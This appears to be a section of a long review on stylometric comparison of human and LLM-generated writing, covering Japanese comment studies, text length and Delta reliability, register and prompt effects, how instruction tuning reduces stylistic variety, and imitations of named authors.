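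The printed effect size for part-of-speech pairs, 0.04, appears to be an error. The averages differ by 0.012 and the standard deviations are 0.031 and 0.032, which gives an effect size of 0.38. With this correction, o1 was closer to people than the other model in phrase patterns, but farther from them in part-of-speech pairs by almost as much. In the printed values, only the difference in phrase patterns looks sizable. The two models were equal on the combined features, so the more advanced model was no more human in style by these measures.

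### What readers made of the comments

Zaitsu and colleagues also tested whether people could tell the AI comments from the human ones. In January 2025, they ran an online survey in Japan and kept the answers of 403 participants after removing those who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes. Each participant read eight comments, one from each AI system and one by a person, and rated how human or machine-like each seemed.

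Participants were right in 44% of their judgements and chose "neither" in another 12%. Excluding the "neither" answers, 50.5% were correct, about the same as chance. Only 45% recognised the human comment as human. (The article's text gives 31.5%, but according to its table, this is the share who thought the Claude comment was human.) The o1 comment was most often judged to be by a person, at 59%.

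The survey used only one comment from each source, and chose short ones to save participants' time. The result for o1 could therefore be due to one persuasive comment. Comparing the participants with the random forest is also a little unfair, because the classifier learned from 449 labelled examples and the participants had none. Still, the o1 comment fooled more people than the GPT-4o one, although o1's comments were no closer to human writing in their function words or grammar. Participants explained their choices by mentioning things like phrasing, unnatural expressions and sentence endings. Readers apparently respond to different features from the ones that separate the texts on a map.

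### Telling the models apart

The heavy overlap among six of the seven systems suggested that their styles might be too similar to distinguish. The group tested this in *Detecting “large language models fingerprint” for Japanese texts generated by six LLMs* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They reused the comments from Claude 3.5, Gemini, Copilot, Llama 3.1 and Perplexity, and replaced those from GPT-4o and o1 with 50 new ones from GPT-5. All six systems had written on the same 50 titles in the same roles, so subject matter could not reveal which system wrote a text.

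A random forest identified the correct system 96% to 97% of the time, depending on the features, compared with 17% for random guessing. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, scored between 89% and 94%. The models' styles were therefore distinct, even though the earlier MDS maps hadn't separated them.

Llama 3.1 had stood apart on the 2025 maps, but on the new maps it overlapped with the other systems, while most of the others separated. The random forest still recognised all 50 of its comments with every set of features, so the overlap on a flat map did not mean that the texts were indistinguishable in the full data. The researchers had switched from MDS to UMAP, which concentrates on each text's nearest neighbours. They had also removed the human comments and replaced the two OpenAI models with GPT-5. Any of these changes could alter the layout, and an MDS map of the new collection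 would help to show which was responsible.

Some of the features that identified AI text were quite superficial. Parentheses and adverbs such as "まず" ("first of all") were among the most useful, and a user could easily ask a model to avoid them. Claude's comments also formed two clusters on the function-word map. Zaitsu and colleagues suggest that a model may have several patterns of generation, and they call the fingerprints preliminary and dependent on context. A simpler possibility is that Claude wrote differently as a citizen than as a business person. They could check this by colouring the map by the role in the prompt.

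## How text length, genre and prompting affect the groups

Groupings can depend on how researchers collect the texts as well as on who wrote them, as Claude's two clusters suggest. Short texts can hide real differences in style, and a mismatch in genre or prompting can create differences unrelated to authorship.

### Chance variation in short texts

Writers use a word at a fairly steady average rate, but the rate in any one text differs from that average by chance. If a word makes up 2% of someone's writing, a 300-word story should contain it about 6 times. The standard deviation of the count is √(300 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 2.4, so counts of 4 or 8 are common. In 5,000 words, the word should appear about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 9.9. As a share of all words, the standard deviation is about 0.8 percentage points in the short text and 0.2 in the long one.

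Less common words are harder to measure in short texts. A word with a true rate of 0.15% is probably among the 100 most frequent in a collection, but it is absent from about 64% of 300-word texts. A single use gives the text a rate of 0.33%, more than double the true rate, and a z-score about 1.5 higher than if the word were absent. Burrows' Delta gives such a word nearly as much weight as "the", even in stories as short as those Beguš collected.

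To see how this blurs groups, suppose people use a word at a true rate of 2% and a model at 3%, people and the model each wrote half the texts, and all other variation is due to chance. The table shows the average difference between two texts' z-scores for that word.

| Text length | Two texts from the same source | One human and one machine text |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 words | 0.79 | 1.49 |
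| 5,000 words | 0.45 | 1.83 |

Without chance variation, the two columns would be 0 and 2.00. Chance variation increases the distance between texts from the same source. It also increases the standard deviation used to calculate the z-scores, which reduces the distance between the groups.

Delta averages over many words, so some of the chance variation cancels out. If 100 words all differed this much, 300-word texts would still form clear groups. But if only 10 of the 100 did, the average Delta between human and machine texts would be 0.03 higher than the average within each group, while chance would typically shift the Delta of any one pair by about 0.08, so many stories would be closest to one from the wrong source. With 5,000-word texts, the 0.03 difference would grow to 0.14.

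Unequal lengths can also make one source look more uniform than another, because a text four times as long has half as much chance variation in its word rates. This may have happened with GPT-4's longer stories. The length gap was much larger in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), where models' reflections on a course exercise averaged 1,578 to 2,329 characters, compared with 440 for real students.

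### How much text attribution needs

The calculations above assume that each word occurs independently, but in real text they bunch together. A page of dialogue, for example, is full of "I" and "you". Experiments on real books give a better idea of how much text is enough.

Eder (2010), in *Does Size Matter?*, drew random words from each of 63 English novels to make samples of 500 to 20,000 words, then used Burrows' Delta to identify the authors. Accuracy rose quickly with length before levelling off. Results were poor below 5,000 words and, in Eder's words, "simply disastrous" below 3,000. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions were wrong, according to a summary by Eder's Computational Stylistics Group. Some other collections needed less text, including English and Latin poetry (about 3,500 words) and Latin prose (about 2,500).

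When Eder used continuous passages instead of random words, accuracy always fell, most of all for the English novels. This is what would happen if occurrences of the same word bunch together in a text. In a few further tests, cluster analysis and multidimensional scaling both did worse than using Delta directly to find the nearest author.

Eder revised his conclusion in *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017). He removed one of 100 English novels at a time, drew 100 random samples from it at each length, and counted how many a program assigned to the right author. For many novels, including Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, fewer than 2,000 words were enough. But accuracy for John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress* never levelled off, and the program never attributed *Catriona* to Robert Louis Stevenson, however long the samples were. The group now puts the minimum at 1,500 to more than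 20,000 words, depending on the text. These samples again consisted of random words, so a continuous passage may need to be longer.

Nobody knows in advance how much of an anonymous text is enough to identify its author. Eder suggests testing repeated samples and measuring how consistently they point to the same author with the Simpson index, the sum of the squares of each author's share of the results. If 90 of 100 samples point to one author and 10 to another, the index is 0.82. If the samples are split evenly among five authors, it is 0.20. The wrong answers for *Catriona* were inconsistent, so a researcher would have had reason to distrust them.

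In *Question on sample size*, a forum discussion that Paul Evans began in 2018, David Hoover wrote that he had got good results from shorter texts, of 500 words or even fewer, although results usually weaken as samples shrink. He added that his tests of the Federalist papers almost always attributed No. 55 to Hamilton. Mosteller and Wallace's evidence for Madison was also weakest for that paper.

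### Why two broad sources may need less text

Eder's program had to choose among 33 novelists, whereas a study of AI writing may only need to separate human from machine texts. Each extra candidate adds a chance of error. If a short text has a 5% chance of looking closer to any particular wrong author than to the right one, the method succeeds 95% of the time with one wrong author but only 19% of the time with 32, assuming the errors are independent.

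The size of the stylistic difference matters too. Eder notes that telling Hemingway from Dickens will always be easier than telling the Brontë sisters apart. If instruction-tuned models share habits that few people have, a text too short to identify a particular person may still be long enough to show those habits.

*Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on encyclopedia-style texts. According to a review, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the classifiers separated human texts from GPT-4's with nearly 98% accuracy. With seven possible sources, the best Matthews correlation, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.87. An accuracy of 98% on two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96, so the task was harder with more sources. Przystalski and colleagues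 limit their conclusion to "a well-defined text type".

A group of short texts can also reveal more about a writer's style than any one of them. Forty stories of 300 words total 12,000 words, enough to estimate a model's average rates fairly well, though a single story gives a poor estimate. Iakovlev and Littvay found a similar effect in 4,000 tweets from Donald Trump's account during his first presidential campaign, when Trump usually tweeted from an Android phone and his staff from an iPhone. Single tweets from the two phones differed only slightly in Delta on average, but batches of 50 were almost perfectly separable.

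### When register looks like authorship

The tweets from the two phones had different authors, but the iPhone tweets also contained more links, hashtags and campaign promotion. On a map based on three-character sequences, the silhouette score for the two phones was 0.21. It fell to 0.09 when Iakovlev and Littvay removed the links, and to 0.08 when they also removed the hashtags, so most of the separation came from formatting. The iPhone tweets were also mostly from later in the campaign, so some of the remaining difference may reflect changes over time.

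Trump's speeches similarly formed two groups, the 14 he gave with a teleprompter and the nine he gave without one. The teleprompter speeches in which he often departed from the script were closer to the improvised ones. The speeches did not group by speechwriter.

Texts in the same format can still separate by register. Comparing newspaper columns by Hague and Moore, Grieve found that Moore told more stories, while Hague argued and explained more. Moore therefore used "was", "he" and "his" more often, and Hague used "be", "to" and "will" more. If people respond to a prompt with anecdotes and a model responds with explanations, their texts could separate in much the same way.

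In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of register across seven instruction-tuned models. The models wrote conversations, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, stories and news. The researchers compared each set with human texts from before ChatGPT's release, using 67 grammatical and vocabulary features. They cut every text to about 400 tokens and used 600 texts per set.

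Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares whole collections instead of pairs of texts:

MMD² = average k(human, human) − 2 × average k(human, machine) + average k(machine, machine)

Here k is the similarity between two texts, which is 1 if their features are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. If human and machine texts follow the same pattern, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. Two random sets of human texts almost always scored below about 0.0025, while every model scored higher in every register.

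Which model wrote most like people depended on the genre. Alibaba's Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. A study of one genre therefore can't establish which model writes most like a person in general.

Some differences reversed between registers. The models used more ordinary nouns than people did in conversation, stories and how-to articles, but fewer in academic writing. Combining registers can cancel out such differences. A classifier trained on all five registers together was 88.1% accurate, while classifiers trained on one register at a time were between 92.0% and 98.8% accurate.

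Whether machine texts were more uniform than human ones also depended on register. The models generally varied less than people in four of the five registers, but more in conversation. The conversation prompts described different speakers and situations in detail, which may have made the models' style more varied.

Some features are less sensitive to genre. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared 14 features across eight models and five kinds of text. Variety of vocabulary and entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its different words, were consistently useful for recognising machine texts. The importance of most other features depended heavily on the model and the kind of text.

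### How a second prompt split the French stories

In the study of French fiction, the models rarely reached the requested 2,560 words on the first attempt, so Pawłowski and Walkowiak often had to send a second prompt asking for a longer story. On their map, each model's stories formed two clusters, while the human passages formed one.

Pawłowski and Walkowiak first tried to explain the clusters by features of the source novels, including the author's gender, the year of publication, the genre, and whether the author was European or African. None of these matched the clusters, but the prompts did. One cluster contained the stories that the models completed after the first prompt, and the other contained those they wrote after the second. The second prompt included the story so far as well as the summary, and the researchers acknowledge that they had accidentally failed to keep all other conditions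 the same.

Someone who didn't know about the second prompt could easily have mistaken the clusters for two kinds of machine author. It is unclear why the prompt had this effect. The models may have padded their drafts with description, or repeated patterns from the text they had already written. To find out, researchers could generate every story both ways and cut all the results to the same length.

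Smaller changes to a prompt may matter less. Nieth and colleagues wrote four more versions of their conversation prompt, changing the order, tone and phrasing of the instructions. The models' distances from human conversation changed, but their ranking did not. Adding examples of human writing usually had a small effect, although it brought Llama 3.1 8B's stories and news articles much closer to human ones.

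Temperature also had a modest effect in one test. When Shan and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, their classifier's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.5%.

### Controls for a sound study

The human and AI texts should match in genre, topic and length. The French study found that asking a model for a certain length is not enough. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a simple solution, pairing each human text with a machine one and cutting both to the length of the shorter. If a model's stories are too short, lowering the common length is safer than asking the model to expand some of them.

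Researchers can also join several short texts into a longer sample. Eder built 8,192-word samples from pieces ranging from two words to 4,096, and every size worked reasonably well. But each joined sample should come from a single person or model. A sample made from 20 people's stories would average their styles, and the result may not resemble any of them.

Every study should record its exact prompts, including any follow-ups, along with the model versions, dates and sampling settings. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports these details for an experiment in which three models rewrote personal stories. Van Nuenen also repeated parts of the experiment under different conditions. The measured changes in style were very similar at three temperatures, with correlations above 0.96. They varied more when the instructions were moved between the system message, which sets a model's general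 behaviour, and the user's message, with a median correlation of 0.82.

Each human writer should contribute several texts, preferably in response to the same assignments as the models, so that researchers can separate variation within writers from variation between them. Using several assignments would also show whether a person's texts still cluster together when the register changes.

Researchers should repeat the analysis with word lists of different lengths and with different distance measures. The Computational Stylistics Group describes an experiment that combined the grammar of Anne Brontë's *Agnes Grey* with words from Thackeray. The text clustered with Brontë's novels when the word list was short, and with Thackeray's when it was long.

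The group has also developed a version of Delta that repeats an attribution 1,000 times, using a randomly chosen number of words each time. In one test, Eder left Oscar Wilde out of the candidates for *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. Ordinary Delta ranked Thomas Hardy first. The repeated runs gave Galsworthy a probability of 54%, Hardy 35% and Charlotte Brontë 11%, which suggested that the true author might be missing. Similarly, if a machine story joins the human branch with 100 words but leaves it with 150, or changes branches between Burrows' Delta and Cosine Delta, researchers should report its position as uncertain instead of counting it as an overlap.

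## Why some older model outputs fall among human texts

If a machine text still falls among human ones after these checks, the model's texts may vary so much that a few fall within the human range, or the model's typical style may be close to human writing. Counting the overlapping texts won't show which is true, because either can produce the same number.

### Scatter and a shifted centre

Suppose that scores on some measure of style follow a bell curve for both human texts and a model's stories. The human texts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 98% of them score below 2. The model's stories average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so only about 2% of them score below 2.

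If the model's average stays at 3 but its standard deviation rises to 1.5, about 25% of its stories score below 2. The share would be the same if the standard deviation stayed at 0.5 and the average fell to 2.33. But the larger standard deviation also puts about 25% of the stories above 4, even further from human writing than the model's usual style, while the lower average puts almost none there.

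With 100 words, the centre of a group is the point with the group's average z-score for every word, and its spread is the mean squared distance of its texts from that point. If the researcher uses squared Euclidean distances, then in a large collection:

mean human–machine distance = squared gap between centres + human spread + machine spread

Two texts from the same source are on average twice that source's spread apart. The table applies this to an invented model.

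| Model | Human–human | Machine–machine | Human–machine | Squared gap between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| More scatter | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Closer centre | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

More scatter among the machine texts raises their average distance from human texts, even though it can send more individual stories into the human range, while moving their centre closer to the human centre lowers that average. A researcher can find the gap between the centres by subtracting half of each within-group average from the human–machine average. For the model with more scatter, the gap is 2.4 − 1.0 − 0.9, or 0.5. This calculation doesn't work for Burrows' Delta, which is a Manhattan distance, but a researcher with the word counts can calculate the centres and spreads directly.

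Nieth and colleagues found that academic introductions by Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B varied about as much as those by people, but were still measurably different from them. Both figures are therefore useful, because a model's writing can be as varied as human writing without matching it.

Some overlaps may come from chance variation in short texts, or from distortion when the texts are plotted in two dimensions, rather than from the model's style. Longer stories would help to identify chance variation, because it shrinks with length while real differences between stories remain. Joining several short stories would not help, because averaging them reduces both the chance variation and the real differences.

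O'Sullivan's GPT-3.5 stories form a looser group and appear scattered, but he didn't report the spread of each group or the gaps between their centres. Other studies have compared models at different stages of training, which gives some idea of what affects the spread and the gaps.

### Continuing human texts

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček tested how well 16 models could continue a human text in the same style. They used a method that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. Biber counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, then looked for features that tend to occur together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in contracts. He reduced the features to six dimensions:

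1. involved (personal and interactive) or informational
2. narrative or non-narrative
3. dependent on the situation, with words such as "here" and "now", or explicit
4. openly persuasive or neutral
5. abstract or non-abstract
6. composed on the spot or carefully integrated

Milička and colleagues gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a collection of contemporary British English and compared what it wrote with the real continuations. For each of six dimensions, they divided the average difference by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts. A model whose texts averaged 2 points too low, with a standard error of 0.2, would be 10 standard errors from the human texts. The overall score is the square root of the sum of the six squared results.

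Most models shifted towards more informational, more explicit and less abstract writing. They reproduced the narrative dimension fairly well.

The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to people overall. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The much older davinci-002, a base model from OpenAI, also did very well, especially on explicitness, where most other models failed, but davinci-002 still differed significantly from people on three of the six dimensions. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and these failed texts had very similar scores on two dimensions.

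GPT-3.5 gave mixed results. Milička and colleagues used it both as a chatbot and in completion mode, in which it continues the text it receives. The two versions wrote similar news and academic prose, but their fiction differed clearly on the first two dimensions. Completion mode did very well at a temperature of 1. At 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, it came second to last of all the settings tested, although the researchers generally found that temperature had no systematic effect. They note that GPT-3.5 in completion mode was not a true base model, because OpenAI had already trained it with human feedback.

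In another test, GPT-3.5 received the long set of instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Its style was then closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt, and it finished at the bottom of the English ranking.

The advantage of base models didn't carry over to Czech. Davinci-002 and Llama 3.1 couldn't produce usable Czech texts, and GPT-3.5 scored about the same in completion mode as in chat mode. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, was about as far from human writing as the worst models were in English.

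These scores measure only the average shift in a model's style, not how much its texts vary. If half of a model's texts were far too informal and the other half far too formal, the two errors would cancel out and the model would score well. Nieth and colleagues also object that 500 words of human text already contain the patterns that the model has to reproduce. A model that continues such a text well may still write in a very different style from a short request, as most chatbots do.

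### The same model before and after tuning

Davinci-002 and GPT-4o differ in size, age and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Comparing the base and tuned versions of one model isolates that effect better. Nieth and colleagues cite such an experiment, in which the base version of Llama was much closer to human writing than the tuned version.

That experiment used two sizes of Llama 3, each in base and tuned versions, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models continued thousands of English texts, including news, fiction, academic articles and podcast transcripts. The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "evading the blow" in "she stepped aside, evading the blow", two to five times as often as people. The base models stayed much closer to human rates on this and many other features, and size made little difference. Classifiers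 could still distinguish the base models' texts from human ones. One that added up the evidence from each feature was right about 75% of the time on the base models' texts, and a random forest, which can also use combinations of features, did much better.

The clearest evidence on scatter comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*. They tested OLMo, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, at four points in its training. Its developers trained a base model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation), and finally on tasks with answers that a program can check (reinforcement learning).

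Li and colleagues used 3,023 human stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. They cut the stories off at 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their length and had each model version write five endings. A separate program turned each ending into 768 numbers that represent its style. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories. The distance is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Nieth and colleagues also used.

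| Training stage | Distance from human style | Variance across stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model was both closest to human style and by far the most varied. The fully trained model was about twice as far away and varied only half as much as people. But MMD compares whole distributions, so it depends on both the average style and the spread around it. Li and colleagues think the base model scored well because its texts varied so widely that they covered much of the human range. If so, its low distance is largely a result of that spread, and its average style may not be especially close to people's. Measuring the distance between the average human style and the model's average style at each stage would show whether it is.

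Part of the sixfold variance may come from the set-up. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the tuned versions were also told to continue it in the same style. The temperature was 1.2, which could well have made the base model's output ramble. Its endings averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human endings. Comparisons among the three tuned versions are more reliable because they all had the same instructions and settings. From supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation, the variance fell from 0.84 to 0.49 and the distance rose from 0.41 to 0.53.

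Variety also drops among a single model's outputs, so the drop doesn't come only from comparing one model with many writers. Li and colleagues measured how much the model's five endings to the same story differed from one another. This variation fell to 83% of the base model's level after supervised fine-tuning and to about 40% after the later stages.

The choice of human texts also affects whether a model's writing seems close to human writing. The *New Yorker* stories differed in style from those by workshop writers and those on the public website, with an MMD of up to 0.61 between collections. When the fully trained model continued the same stories, the largest MMD between collections was 0.01. On a two-dimensional map, its endings overlapped with the workshop and website stories but not with those from *The New Yorker*. A tuned model's stories could therefore fall among amateur stories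 and still be far from professional ones. This may be relevant to O'Sullivan's study, since his human writers were mostly amateurs, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 overlapped with them more than GPT-4 did.

In some ways, the base model was further from people than the fully trained model. Li and colleagues used a classifier to label the main emotion in each sentence. People expressed conflict in about 20% of sentences, the base model in 47% and the fully trained model in 7.5%. By the paper's percentages, the fully trained model was closer to people than the base model on conflict and surprise, and about equally far away on neutral sentences, although the paper states that it was further away on all three.

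After tuning, stories from three other model families, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, showed similar changes in emotion and moved between topics in more even steps. Their loss of stylistic variety was less consistent, so OLMo's figures may not be typical.

### More predictable sentences

Tuning may reduce scatter because it makes a model's choice of words more predictable. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested this with 28 models. Each model received a published story up to a certain sentence and wrote the next one. Sui then used the same model to calculate how surprising its own sentence and the author's real sentence were.

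A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, a token with a probability of one half scores 1 and one with a probability of one eighth scores 3. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the table gives the typical surprise of the human sentences divided by that of the model's own sentences.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
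| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

Human sentences were at least twice as surprising to every model as its own. This ratio was usually higher after tuning, though it hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. The increase was smaller in larger models, at 38% for the smallest OLMo 2 model and 8% for the largest.

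Some gap is expected because a model tends to write sentences it finds probable. Sui therefore relied mainly on another measure, which compares a sentence's probability with and without the preceding story. This measure gives weaker support to the idea that tuning widens the gap. For the *New Yorker* stories, the gap widened in seven of the 11 pairs of base and tuned models, narrowed in three and stayed the same in one.

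These results concern how widely a model's stories scatter more than where their centre lies. A model with fewer likely ways to continue a sentence will probably write stories that resemble one another more. But a model can become more predictable without changing how often it uses "the" or "of", so Sui's ratios can't show whether its stories would form a tighter group under Burrows' Delta.

### Two generations of news writing

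*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compares older base models with newer instruction-tuned ones. It extends Zamaraeva and colleagues' comparison of New York Times paragraphs by adding newspaper text from 2025 and paragraphs by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The older generated paragraphs came from the first Llama models, Falcon 7B and an earlier version of Mistral 7B.

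They measured variety with the Shannon index, which ecologists use to describe the mix of species in a habitat:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of grammatical constructions that are of type i. Four equally common constructions give an index of 1.39. If one construction makes up 97% and the other three 1% each, the index is 0.17.

The journalists used a wider variety of grammatical constructions than any model, and the newer models used the narrowest. But the older models used a wider variety of lexical types than the journalists, while the newer models used fewer. Lexical types are detailed classes of words, such as verbs that take a particular kind of clause. The newspaper's writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

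The older models were much closer than the newer ones to human journalists in their share of short sentences, those with no more than 15 tokens. Such sentences made up 32% to 33% of the journalists' writing, 35% to 39% of the older models' and only 1% to 4% of the newer models'.

However, the models' age, training and prompts all changed together. Besides the headline and opening words, the newer models' prompts included instructions to write as a professional journalist and produce one paragraph of about two or three sentences. That request may have led them to fit more into each sentence. The Shannon index also pools all of a model's paragraphs, so it doesn't measure how much they differ from one another. A model that used the same wide mix of constructions in every paragraph would have a high index and very little scatter.

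### Training stage, age and GPT-3.5

A model's training stage may matter more than its age. Llama 3.1 is newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet its base version came closest to human writing in the benchmark of English texts. Davinci-002, which is much older, also came close. Neither of these two models had gone through instruction tuning. The OLMo experiment also supports this explanation, since the four versions it compared all came from one base model.

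The amount of tuning might matter too. Nieth and colleagues point out that in every register except conversation, text from Apertus 70B, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human text than text from Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on more than 10 million. They offer the role of tuning only as a hypothesis. The two models also differ in their original training data, which could explain the result equally well.

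Beguš used the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 chatbot, so none of this directly explains why some of its short stories fell among human ones. If tuning moves a model away from human style, the chatbot's stories should have stood apart, as most of them did.

GPT-3.5's stories seem more likely to overlap with human texts because they vary widely in style than because their average style is closer to human writing. A closer average seems unlikely given how badly GPT-3.5 did in the benchmark with ChatGPT's own instructions, although that test doesn't rule it out because it used a different task and a later version of the model. Some of the variation may come from the stories that Beguš generated in a single browser window, where GPT-3.5 continued her prompt much as a base model would. If most of the overlapping stories came from that window, the way the model responded to the prompt would explain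 the overlap better than its age.

Researchers could check this with the existing stories. They could also cut the stories to the same length and calculate the centre and spread of each model's group. Forty stories are enough for a fairly good estimate of the centre, because the standard error of a word's average rate is about 16% of that rate's standard deviation across the stories. If GPT-3.5's centre were no closer to the human centre than GPT-4's but its spread were larger, scatter would be the better explanation.

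### Imitations of a human comment

AI text can also overlap with human text because the prompt contains human writing. In their 2024 study of Japanese public comments, Zaitsu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 100 comments from only the title of a government consultation. They then gave each model 100 complete human comments and asked it to imitate the content and style of each one.

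On most of the MDS maps, the comments written from titles were completely separate from the human ones. The imitations lay between the two groups, and some overlapped with human comments. The exception was the map of comma positions, where all the groups were mixed.

Zaitsu and colleagues suggest that the models started from a human comment and moved it towards their own style. They noticed that ChatGPT often just replaced some of the words, for example changing "ignorant" to "fool". Some imitations may therefore have looked human because they kept much of the original sentence structure, rather than because the models produced a human-like style on their own.

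The researchers also concluded from the maps, especially those for phrase patterns and parts of speech, that GPT-4's imitations were further from human writing than GPT-3.5's. They suggested that a more capable model rewrites the original more thoroughly. But their table of average distances, calculated from the full data, doesn't support that conclusion.

| Features | GPT-3.5, title only | GPT-4, title only | GPT-3.5, imitation | GPT-4, imitation |
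|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase patterns | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Part-of-speech pairs | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Part-of-speech triples | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Particle pairs | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Comma positions | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Function words | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

GPT-4's imitations were slightly further from human comments than GPT-3.5's on the two part-of-speech measures, slightly closer on three others, and equally far on particle pairs. None of these differences is larger than 0.02, while the standard deviations range from 0.03 to 0.09. GPT-4's imitations were closer to human comments on phrase patterns in the table, which contradicts the researchers' reading of the map. The maps probably exaggerated a difference that is very small or absent in the full data.

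A random forest's results also differed little between the two models. Using the four most effective kinds of feature together, it misclassified six of GPT-3.5's 100 imitations and five of GPT-4's as human comments. It misclassified none of the 200 comments written from titles alone, so providing a human comment to imitate had a much clearer effect than changing the model.

The averages in the table also can't show how much of its source each imitation kept. To find out, researchers could compare each imitation with its own source and with the other 99 human comments. If the imitations were much closer to their own sources, even in function words and sentence structure, borrowed wording would be a likely cause of the overlap.

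## What imitation, fine-tuning and AI rewriting do to the separation

The Japanese imitations were close to human comments partly because each prompt included a human comment. A user can also give a model only an author's name, train it on the author's books, or ask it to improve a person's draft. Some of the resulting texts are still easy to tell from human ones, while others mix human and machine writing.

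### Imitating a named writer

*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested how well models could write like Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth, Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The study used 300 real poems by each poet and 3,000 real tweets by each politician. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote the same number of imitations from a one-sentence prompt that gave the author's name and a topic.

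Alsadhan then tested whether classifiers could distinguish each author's texts from one model's imitations of them. After training on labelled examples, BERT, a small language model, was right 90% to 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. XGBoost was right 84% to 96% of the time using only eight features: perplexity, three readability formulas and four scores from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories.

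Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise per token in bits, so an average surprise of 6 bits gives a perplexity of 64. Alsadhan calculated it with GPT-2, an older model that generated none of the texts. The table gives the median perplexities.

| Author | Human texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
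| Whitman | 82.1 | 58.7 | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Wordsworth | 110.8 | 61.9 | 100.0 | 111.3 |
| Trump | 65.3 | 38.3 | 52.2 | 31.9 |
| Obama | 63.8 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 17.9 |

In 10 of the 12 cases, the imitations were more predictable than the originals. Claude's imitations matched both poets almost exactly, yet XGBoost recognised them more reliably than those of the other two models. This may be partly because their perplexity varied less. The middle half of Claude's imitations spanned 23 points of perplexity, compared with 49 for Whitman's poems.

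The imitations' emotional tone was often far from that of the originals. On a scale where 100 is the most positive, Obama's tweets had a median of 20, while the models' imitations had medians between 78 and 97. Alsadhan attributes this to a positive bias from training with human feedback. But Gemini's imitations of Trump's tweets scored 3, while Trump's own scored 20, so the models may instead have exaggerated each man's public image.

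Readability converged only partly with the originals. Alsadhan concludes that it did converge, because the three readability formulas contributed little to the classifiers, but 26 of the 36 comparisons between a human median and a model's showed a statistically significant difference. With 3,000 tweets, even a trivial difference can be significant, but some of the differences in the poems were large. On a readability scale from 0 to 100, Wordsworth's poems scored 68 and Claude's imitations scored 54.

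The accuracy figures for tweets may be too high. By the study's word counts, Gemini's 3,000 imitations of Trump's tweets contained only about 600 different words, compared with about 5,000 in Trump's own. The models wrote only about economics and health care, and it is unclear whether the real tweets were limited to those topics. With such a small vocabulary, Gemini's tweets must have repeated one another heavily, so the training data probably included near-copies of the test tweets.

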